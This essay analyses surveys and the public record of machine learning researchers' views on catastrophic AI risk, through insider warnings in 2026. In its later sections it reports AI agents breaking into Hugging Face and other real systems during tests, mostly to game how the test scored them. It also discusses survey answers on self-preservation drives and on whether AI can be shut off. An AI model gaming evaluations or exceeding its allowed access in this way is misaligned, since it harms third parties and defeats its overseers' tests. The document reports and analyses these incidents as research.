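Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The group averages below are consistent with groups of about seven safety researchers, 55 academics and 14 people in industry, so some respondents skipped these questions or belonged to none of the three groups.

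| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
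| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

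Safety researchers differ most from academics and industry staff on whether the risks are overstated and whether we can turn AI off. The three groups give similar answers about self-preservation. There are so few safety researchers that one person moving from "strongly disagree" to "neutral" would change their average by almost 0.3. On most statements, the difference between academics and industry staff could be due to chance.

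Field stresses that 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 42% said that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The two shares add up to 119%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. By the same reasoning, at least 20% said both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are generally overstated.

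Their answers could be consistent. The statement about concern doesn't mention AGI, so a respondent could have been thinking of autonomous weapons, or of what one of them called "slow structural harms to society". Agreeing that somebody ought to be concerned about a catastrophe is also easy, because it doesn't commit anyone to changing their work. The 77% is therefore good evidence that researchers consider the subject legitimate, but weak evidence that they fear a machine takeover.

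### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Field found that people who expect future AIs to be mere tools also tend to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with the tool view generally want AGI sooner.

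When Field asked a free-text question about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, two people gave opposing answers. One named the belief that AIs "can be turned off if they behave badly", and the other named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys us.

These beliefs cluster together, but that doesn't show that researchers divide into two camps. Taller people also tend to be heavier, but most people are neither tall and heavy nor short and light. For the statement that future AIs will be tools, the average answer was 3.06 and the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers spread around the average) was 1.07. It would have been 2 if respondents had split evenly between the two ends of the scale. These figures mean that at most 29% can have chosen "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", so most chose an answer in between.

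*The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper, cites Field's survey but still describes "two polarized camps" among experts. That description fits Yann LeCun, whose estimate the paper gives as 0%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is close to 100%, but not most of the people who answered Field's survey.

### Not having read the arguments

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. He asked respondents how well they knew several of its terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with different goals will seek similar means, such as staying switched on.

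His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it. Field also writes that 8% had heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should do what we would want if we were wiser and better informed. That figure is again the share who knew it well or fairly well.

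Just over half of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At most 37% knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence", so at least 14% accepted roughly that prediction without knowing the term. Many also didn't know jargon from their own field, and about 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

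The main statistical evidence is a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other:

(−0.23)² ≈ 0.053

Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in this kind of scepticism, and other factors or chance account for the rest. On the five-point scale, someone whose familiarity is one standard deviation above average would agree about a quarter of a point less than average. Field's conclusion overstates the relationship by describing lack of familiarity as "strongly correlated" with lower concern. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.4.

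The handful of safety researchers may explain most of the correlation between familiarity and calling the risks overstated. If their familiarity averaged two standard deviations above everyone else's, and familiarity made no difference among the others, the correlation for the whole sample would still be around −0.2, because the safety researchers were so much less likely to call the risks overstated. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without them.

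He also compared people who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, with those who knew it less well. In the familiar group, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the familiar group had only about 26 people and probably included most of the safety researchers. If there were seven safety researchers, none of them can have agreed, because their average score was 1.29. If all seven were in the familiar group, about 21% of its other members agreed, and chance could explain much of the remaining gap between 21% and 41%.

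Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that reading reduces scepticism, since people who find a risk plausible also read more about it. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats the correlation as a cause when it reports that Field "shows" that disagreement comes partly from exposure to safety ideas.

Field did run a test that could separate the two. He assigned each respondent at random to one of four short readings:

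- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on why it is hard to give machines the right goals;
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which mostly concerns other technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of the near future;
- a WIRED article about AI misuse that doesn't mention AGI or extinction, for comparison.

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their ratings moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect. They liked Russell's excerpt best.

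Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing groups that small will usually detect an effect only if it shifts answers by well over half a point on the five-point scale, and few essays change opinions that much in five minutes. Field takes the result as support for the idea that experts have firm worldviews that new arguments don't easily change, but it is just as consistent with a real effect too small for his sample to detect.

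Some people read the argument, disagreed with it and gave reasons. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another complained that the author had extended a graph without asking whether progress might level off. Klainerman makes a more careful version of this objection.

Gates's interviews suggest that an hour's conversation may affect people's beliefs more than a short text does. Of 82 people who answered a follow-up email five or six months later, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. About 60% of those who hadn't accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. But Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved, and he had no comparison group.

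The interviews also contain evidence that familiarity does not have a large effect. Only 41% of interviewees had heard of AI alignment. A little over six in ten of them accepted the argument that AI would fail to do what its designers intended, as did a little over half (30 people) of those who hadn't heard of alignment. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer was the same for people who had hardly thought about the subject as for everyone else.

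Ignorance probably explains a little of the disagreement. It can't explain LeCun's, since he has argued with safety advocates for years. Blaming ignorance also gives advocates an excuse to lecture people whose objections they ought to answer.

### Who goes into safety work

The opposite explanation is that people become safety researchers because they are already worried. In Field's sample, this would account for the large gap between safety researchers and everyone else. It would also account for much of the link between familiarity and concern, since someone who joins a fellowship on AI risk will soon learn terms like "instrumental convergence".

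Belief that AGI will happen seems to come before interest in alignment research. Of the interviewees who thought AGI would happen at some point, 22% were interested in alignment research or already doing it. None of those who thought AGI would never happen were doing or interested in it, although Gates usually didn't ask them.

Accepting the first argument made little difference to people's interest in alignment research. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who didn't. Those who weren't interested often had other priorities or skills, or thought the problem wasn't theirs to solve. None of the 13 people who expressed an interest later reported doing anything new at work. Worry may be necessary for a career in AI safety, but it clearly isn't enough. A sceptic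 therefore can't assume that the people still working in ordinary machine learning are all unpersuaded.

What happens after people join may matter as much. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) study the field's "epistemic culture", meaning its shared habits of producing and judging knowledge. They examine online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other.

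They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows the same community's online forums, chooses her career partly on what she learns there, and goes to work on language models at a technology company. The FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, also helped spread these ideas in 2022 by funding many of the organisations and projects that promoted them, until FTX went bankrupt.

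This is a good account of how a belief could spread and last without much outside criticism. It also makes agreement among safety researchers weaker evidence, because 59 people who learned from the same essays didn't form their views entirely independently. But Ahmed and colleagues don't measure whether anyone became more worried after joining. Medical students also read the same textbooks and come to agree about germs, and their shared training isn't evidence that they are wrong.

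The study deliberately leaves other communities aside, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than ordinary machine learning. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose introduction criticises mainstream computer science for a similar fault. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the introduction as arguing that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can say in the field's publications. If that is right, sceptical researchers may be as influenced by their surroundings as alarmed safety advocates are.

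AI safety is unusual in that much of it developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that its researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building a separate intellectual community, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Outsiders may struggle to find out what these researchers think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts to establish which views were agreed, contested or fringe, because many of their ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. If the arguments have not been written down, it is a little unfair to blame sceptics for not having read them.

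### Distance from the technology

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described another pattern in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew what could be wrong with them, so they were fairly uncertain. People loyal to the missile programme who didn't produce the figures trusted them most, while its critics and people who supported rival weapons trusted them least. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough".

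In AI, this would mean the people who build the most capable models are less sure what those models will do than managers, investors or enthusiastic users are. That would fit the public warnings by company insiders, though the few who speak up may not be typical of their colleagues.

Field's survey doesn't show a clear trough. Academics and industry staff gave similar average answers, but Field doesn't report the spread within each group, so an average near the middle could come from uncertain people or from confident people who disagree. The safety researchers gave the strongest answers. If there were seven of them, at least five must have strongly disagreed that we can always turn AI off.

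Whether that supports MacKenzie's theory depends on how we classify them. They were slightly less familiar than others with the harder machine learning terms, so a sceptic could say that they are committed to a theory but slightly removed from the technology, which is where MacKenzie would expect the most certainty. A safety researcher could answer that she produces the knowledge about AI's dangers and that the ordinary engineer is removed from it. If MacKenzie's theory fits both descriptions, this evidence can't test it.

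The research areas of the people Gates interviewed don't settle why researchers disagree either. Based on online profiles, 58% of interviewees in language processing and 57% in computer vision didn't accept the first argument, compared with 30% in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. The language researchers worked fairly close to the technology that became ChatGPT a few months later. For deep learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI, the figure was 35% when Gates's team used online profiles and 55% when it used people's own descriptions of their work. The groups had only 10 to 26 people, so either figure could easily be off by a lot.

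A proper test would record how each researcher works with frontier models and ask for a range as well as a best guess. Wider ranges from the people who build the models than from their managers would support the theory. Career labels such as "industry" are too broad for this test because they cover both groups.

### Numbers that researchers do not carry around

Many researchers may have no settled estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The UCL survey gave some reason to suspect that they don't quite believe the figures they write down. Some of their disagreement may therefore come from numbers they made up on the spot.

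The interviews partly support this. At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the same argument within an hour. Of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also estimated when it might. Of those who expected AGI, 28% gave a very wide range of dates. The AI Impacts respondents who judged one cause of catastrophe more likely than all causes combined fit the same pattern.

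Such people may be wary of long chains of reasoning rather than confident that AI is safe. Field cites the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes two approaches to AI safety. Researchers who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach start from very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible with today's. A researcher trained in the engineering approach may see no flaw in the argument that AI could cause human extinction and still give it little weight, because long arguments without data have often turned out wrong.

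This would explain why so many people consider the subject legitimate and so few change their work. It also makes the median a less useful summary of what researchers believe. The numbers still mean something, since people who hadn't thought about a risk can find it plausible when somebody asks. The explanation doesn't fit LeCun or Yampolskiy, who both give firm answers and defend them.

If this explanation is right, events should change more minds than essays. Some of Gates's interviewees who didn't want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is much closer to such an example than anything they could have seen in early 2022, so asking the same people again would be worthwhile.

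## How machine learning has received safety advocates

Machine learning researchers once ignored people who argued that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, senior staff at the leading AI companies were making the argument themselves, though it had changed little in twenty years. Researchers' statements, letters and jokes offer some evidence of whether arguments, the standing of the speaker, or events change their minds. That evidence is limited because most researchers have never commented publicly on the subject.

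### An outsider's cause

Debates about superhuman AI go back to online forums in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to popularise worries about it, was a self-taught writer with no university degree. He first thought a superintelligence would be friendly, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to help build one. He later decided it could wipe us out, and the institute began working to prevent that. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

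Yudkowsky and his colleagues published little at the major machine learning conferences, and few machine learning researchers responded to them. The closest thing to an official reply came from a panel that the AAAI convened in 2008 and 2009. Its members were generally sceptical that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, but they wanted more research on how to stop complex systems from behaving unexpectedly.

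A few researchers in the field took the idea seriously. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited Yudkowsky's work on "friendly AI" in the 2009 edition of their standard textbook, and Shane Legg of DeepMind said in 2011 that he considered AI the number one risk of the century.

Warnings of extinction are older than the AI companies that now repeat them, which counts against one version of the hype charge, Ball's claim that the AI industry itself imposed the story. Yudkowsky had no AI product to sell, although he did depend on donors who took the danger seriously. Ball's claim fits the present better, since some of the people who listened to Yudkowsky went on to run AI companies.

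### Bostrom, the open letter and Mars

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought warnings about superintelligent AI to a wide audience in 2014 with his bestseller *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk recommended the book and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Practitioners were less impressed, and that November the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

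In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and the founders of DeepMind. The letter asked for AI systems that do what we want, and for work on law, ethics and security as well as on control. It didn't mention extinction, so even a researcher who thought Bostrom was talking nonsense could sign it, and the signatures don't show that the field had suddenly come to agree with him.

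Two months later Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng allowed that killer robots might exist in the far future, but he thought nobody could do useful work on the problem yet. Russell later answered that the better comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what we would breathe when we got there.

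When AI Impacts surveyed researchers a year after Ng's joke, their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence was already 5%. The joke is often quoted as if it were the field's opinion, but many researchers who would never have defended Yudkowsky at a conference apparently thought there was some chance he was right.

Some younger researchers found a way to work on safety without defending him. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and three others published a paper on accidents in machine learning, with everyday examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. They wrote that people could discuss such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios. This approach made safety a respectable research topic but left out the most alarming claim. Amodei, Christiano and Schulman also play a part in the events of 2026.

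### 2023: eminent converts

Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio, who had signed the call for a six-month pause, changed his mind in the same months. By 2024 he was having trouble sleeping, he told The New York Times for *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. He feared that an AI would engineer a pathogen to eliminate humanity.

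Both men had watched chatbots improve much faster than they expected. They had no new argument, but they added credibility, since nobody could say that two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, didn't understand neural networks.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk at the end of that May. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it along with Hinton, Bengio and several hundred others. Unlike the 2015 letter, it mentioned extinction explicitly, so anyone who signed it was publicly treating the subject as serious. But it included no probability, date or remedy, and the signatories disagreed about all three.

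Colleagues objected immediately, and few argued that the danger was far away. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the Signal Foundation, told MIT Technology Review that "ghost stories are contagious", according to OODA Loop. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had already responded to the call for a pause by saying that harm comes from the choices of people and companies, not from imaginary digital minds. Schneier on Security (2023) grouped the opposing camps by whether they talked about safety, ethics, security or economics, and described the "doomsayers" as the loudest. Leaders disagreed even within companies, as at Microsoft, where the chief technology officer signed the statement while the chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving.

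Ng's objection also changed. In 2015 he had thought the warnings premature. In June 2023 he recorded a friendly conversation with Hinton, after which both said that AI scientists should reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have. By October he was accusing large technology companies of using the fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their competitors, an objection that became natural once the people giving the warnings ran the leading companies.

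### The book of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with current methods will lose control of it, and that it will then kill everyone.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement and returned to it a year later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), where he recalls that the New York Times compared it to Scientology. Marcus was kinder. He thinks the book works as a call to take AI risk seriously and as entertaining science fiction, but he finds its account of how a machine would exterminate humanity weak and unconvincing.

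Marcus says he has never seen a safety advocate explain with any sophistication how a machine would kill every last person, even if it were superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged. He adds that safety advocates seem to know nothing about how wars work. This is a serious objection to the word "everyone" in the book's title. It has less force against warnings of a permanent loss of control, which a machine could bring about while leaving billions of people alive.

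Marcus has long criticised the field's reliance on neural networks, so his verdict isn't that of a typical machine learning researcher. The Times review is even weaker evidence of researchers' views, because a novelist and essayist wrote it. Yudkowsky's writing had moved from web forums to the bestseller list, but sales don't show that the field had accepted his argument.

### The summer of 2026

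In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, they found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to beat it.

That motive can support either side. A sceptic would point out that the agents weren't trying to seize power. But safety advocates had said for years that a system with a trivial goal might do something terrible to reach it, and to get a test score, these agents committed what would be a crime if people did it.

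OpenAI later disclosed at least 13 similar incidents, according to CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* In July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, the company first attributed the break-ins mostly to operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Since even Anthropic, which had the logs, changed its explanation, outsiders had good reason to disagree about what had gone wrong.

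Before the end of July, employees of the leading companies had signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to coordinate a global slowdown so that companies could develop AI more safely. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, introduced it with the words "After the warning shots come the pleas".

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories on 28 July:

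| Signatories on 28 July 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Other employers | 18 | 2% |
| All | 1,134 | 100% |

Import AI later put the total at about 1,337. Schulman, by then chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, headed the list in July, with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Anthropic below him. They were asking a government to help slow them down, whereas in 2015 such people had signed a request for more research.

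Someone can support a slowdown without believing warnings of extinction. A signatory might have worried about cyberattacks or unemployment, or just wanted rivals to slow down too. The 1,134 signatures also can't be turned into a share of staff who agree, since nobody knows how many people saw the statement and decided not to sign. Of the signatories, 267 withheld their names. Some may just value their privacy, but others probably thought that signing publicly could hurt them, even alongside the company's chief scientist.

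### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In a thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the thread drew more than 125 million views.

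Coxon denied in advance that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press and express fear in private. His own finances make his denial somewhat more credible, because he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He may own shares in OpenAI from his earlier job there, but he accused that company too.

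The former Anthropic researcher's account of the company was milder than the headlines. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what it would do as the race got tighter. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't clever enough to outsmart us. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him calling the race a "hubristic gamble", so someone who had helped to train the models was now making the charge of hubris.

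Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a later post, included in Financial Express' *I resigned from Anthropic* (2026), he said he considers the risk from present models low. He worries about a superintelligence that arises as AI systems improve themselves, and said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

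The claims soon became less accurate as other people repeated them. The Los Angeles Times' summary changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which shortens his deadline by about six years. CBS News attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon, who had made a claim about what his colleagues believed but hadn't offered a probability.

That claim has some support. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how to supervise systems more capable than people. He wrote that AI developers do believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, worry grows with access to the most advanced systems, but that access may not be the cause. Anthropic's most senior people are often its earliest, and they left OpenAI to found it partly because of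 disagreement over AI's dangers, so they may have been worried before they were senior.

When the BBC asked several people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the warnings, some answered "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian summary of the BBC's report. A former colleague of Coxon's at OpenAI thought his fear was exaggerated because he offered so little detail or evidence. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a safety research company, said some of the mockery arose because the idea that AI might kill everyone was already familiar to company staff.

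Coxon himself had said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, so the laughter contradicts a careless reading of his thread more than the thread itself. Some of "the people building AI" are evidently frightened and others find that fear funny, but the record doesn't show how many there are of each.

### Christiano, Amodei and the Palisade interviews

Coxon's thread followed other warnings. A few hours earlier, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Days before that, OpenAI's leaders had said that AI was entering a scary and uncontrollable phase, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

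Within two days, Christiano, by now one of the most respected researchers in AI safety, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He had worried for many years about losing control of AI, so the notable part of his statement is how soon he thought it could happen.

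Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on 12 September for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. He proposed independent inspectors inside every AI company, safety legislation from Congress, and talks with China on guardrails that would bind both countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Amodei also suggested that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He told CBS News that the industry had lied to people for too long about the risks of its technology.

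Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought Amodei had asked for too little. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem, and that any of them could stop. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher who formerly worked with Google and doesn't fear extinction, made nearly the same complaint. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she says nobody can demand a stop while claiming to be the only one responsible enough to continue.

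Their agreement is significant because Irving puts the chance of extinction at about one half. The usual defence is that a worse rival would otherwise win the race. That would be easier to believe if Amodei said under what conditions Anthropic would stop even if its rivals continued.

Irving gave his estimate in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests whether people can control advanced AI models. With his and another from the series, the main insider warnings look like this:

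| Speaker | Employer | Outcome | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Formerly OpenAI and Anthropic | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could"; no figure |
| Hubinger | Anthropic | AI kills everyone | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Anthropic | Extinction or similarly bad | Next few years | "Could"; no figure |
| Christiano | Formerly OpenAI | Irreversible loss of control | Very near term | "Meaningful risk" |
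| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date reported | At least 10% |
| Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date reported | About 50% |

Only Hubinger gave an outcome, a deadline and a number. Nanda calls his own figure ridiculously high and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

Palisade Research recorded 22 interviews and has published 12 of them. It admits that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the series, is Palisade's executive director.

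Twelve videos can therefore show that such people exist in the companies and what their reasons are, but very little about how common they are. If only 1% of employees at a hypothetical company of 5,000 thought extinction was as likely as not, that would be 50 people, enough for four such series.

Palisade asks its interviewees whether warnings about superintelligent AI are marketing. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind gives the most candid answer, which Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* also singles out. She says viewers should absolutely be suspicious of her claims, because the lab pays her.

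### How academics and sceptics answered

Marcus argued that Coxon's three years inside the companies qualified him to report what people there think, but not to predict how a conflict between people and machines would go. He found some of what Coxon reported damning, and defended him against critics who had lied about his career. In his first response, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus called Coxon's account of the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", though he thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon.

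Marcus accepts that many of the warnings are sincere but still blames the people who give them. He says that every time they announce the end of the world, investors give the companies billions more, and that a decade of such talk has, on balance, made those companies richer and more powerful. He doesn't show that the warnings, rather than the promises about AI, bring in the money.

Hooker asks for evidence. She recalls that Altman thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was too dangerous to release, and says this now seems a quaint memory. The episode is a fair example of a false alarm and a reason to discount OpenAI's next warning. But OpenAI said in 2019 that it feared people would use GPT-2 for fake news and spam, so the episode is little evidence about whether machines could escape control. Hooker also calls a slowdown largely cosmetic because capable models are already on people's phones.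 That doesn't answer Hubinger, who says those models are not the ones he fears.

Stuart Geiger, who works on AI and data ethics at UC San Diego, says in KPBS's *Could AI really lead to the end of humanity?* that anyone who offers a numerical prediction of extinction may be telling a science fiction story. He won't call extinction impossible, but he is less afraid of an AI seizing a nuclear power plant than of an operator pointing a phone at the control panel and asking a chatbot what is going on.

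Security researchers gave the most practical reply because they study how computers are broken into. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He said alignment looks much harder than his own work, which is partly why he would start with better security. But Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, thinks a large enough group of capable agents working together will eventually get past existing defences, which are designed for human attackers, who have to sleep.

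Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. That is true, but Hubinger had put the probability at "more than 10%" and had not called it inevitable.

Other critics asked why anyone should listen to company staff in the first place. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, holds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. The Washington Post's editorial board, which The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes, wrote that the builders have no "special knowledge" of machines that don't exist yet. (The paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI company in 2025.)

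Ten years earlier, Etzioni had made the opposite complaint, discounting Bostrom and Müller's survey because too many of its respondents came from the fringes of the field. Either complaint can be fair when applied to a particular speaker. But someone who makes both rejects outsiders for knowing too little and insiders for being too close, which leaves nobody whose warning they would accept.

The disagreement continued into October. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay published on 8 October for a British campaign against AI companies, called the warnings criti-hype and said there was no evidence that AI improves itself. The companies do report that each model helps to build the next, but this is their own account, and it falls well short of an AI that builds its successor unaided. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), an interview published the same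 day as the essay, Kaplan said that the real risks lay elsewhere.

### Arguments, standing or events

There were hardly any new arguments, so they can't explain the change. When CBS News asked why an AI would want to wipe us out, Hinton imagined a machine that has the goal of cutting carbon dioxide and decides to get rid of people. This is the same problem as in the King Midas story, and Yudkowsky or Bostrom could have given the example 15 years earlier. The old arguments still affect how people interpret events. To someone who knows them, the Hugging Face break-in looks like a small example of a predicted failure, while Dinaburg sees a security incident.

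The speakers' standing mattered in 2023, when it became hard to dismiss the worry as coming from people who didn't understand the technology. Standing explains less about the reaction in 2026. Coxon was no more eminent than Mrinank Sharma or Alex Turner, had been at Anthropic for four months and didn't work on safety, yet caused a much greater stir than either. Sharma, who worked on AI safety at Anthropic, resigned in February with the warning that the "world is in peril". Turner left Google DeepMind in protest that summer, after it permitted what Down To Earth's *We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans* calls "killer drones".

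Several things differed in September. Coxon was blunter than Sharma, who wrote cryptically and left to study poetry, and a senior colleague backed Coxon within hours. Companies' AI agents had also spent the summer breaking into other people's computers. Coxon told WIRED that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach helped prompt him to speak out, though he said the problem was broader. With so few cases, nobody can separate these causes, but the break-ins are the strongest candidate because they seem to have influenced both Coxon and his audience. Hinton and Bengio had also changed their minds because of what they saw machines do.

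Hooker, Marcus and Geiger all knew about the break-ins and still thought extinction was a distraction. The summer's events seem mainly to have made insiders more willing to say in public what some of them already thought. According to an interview that Qureshi summarises, "doomer" had become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, suggesting a pessimist who lacked drive and disliked technology. Insiders could risk that label more easily after several chief scientists had signed a statement, and more easily still after Hubinger had given a number and kept his job.

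If that is right, researchers' private opinions may have changed much less than news coverage has. AI Impacts found that their estimates of the probability of catastrophe had risen only modestly by December 2024. But that survey closed 19 months before the Hugging Face break-in, so only a new round could show whether researchers who never signed or posted anything have also changed their minds.

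## How machine learning has received the sceptics

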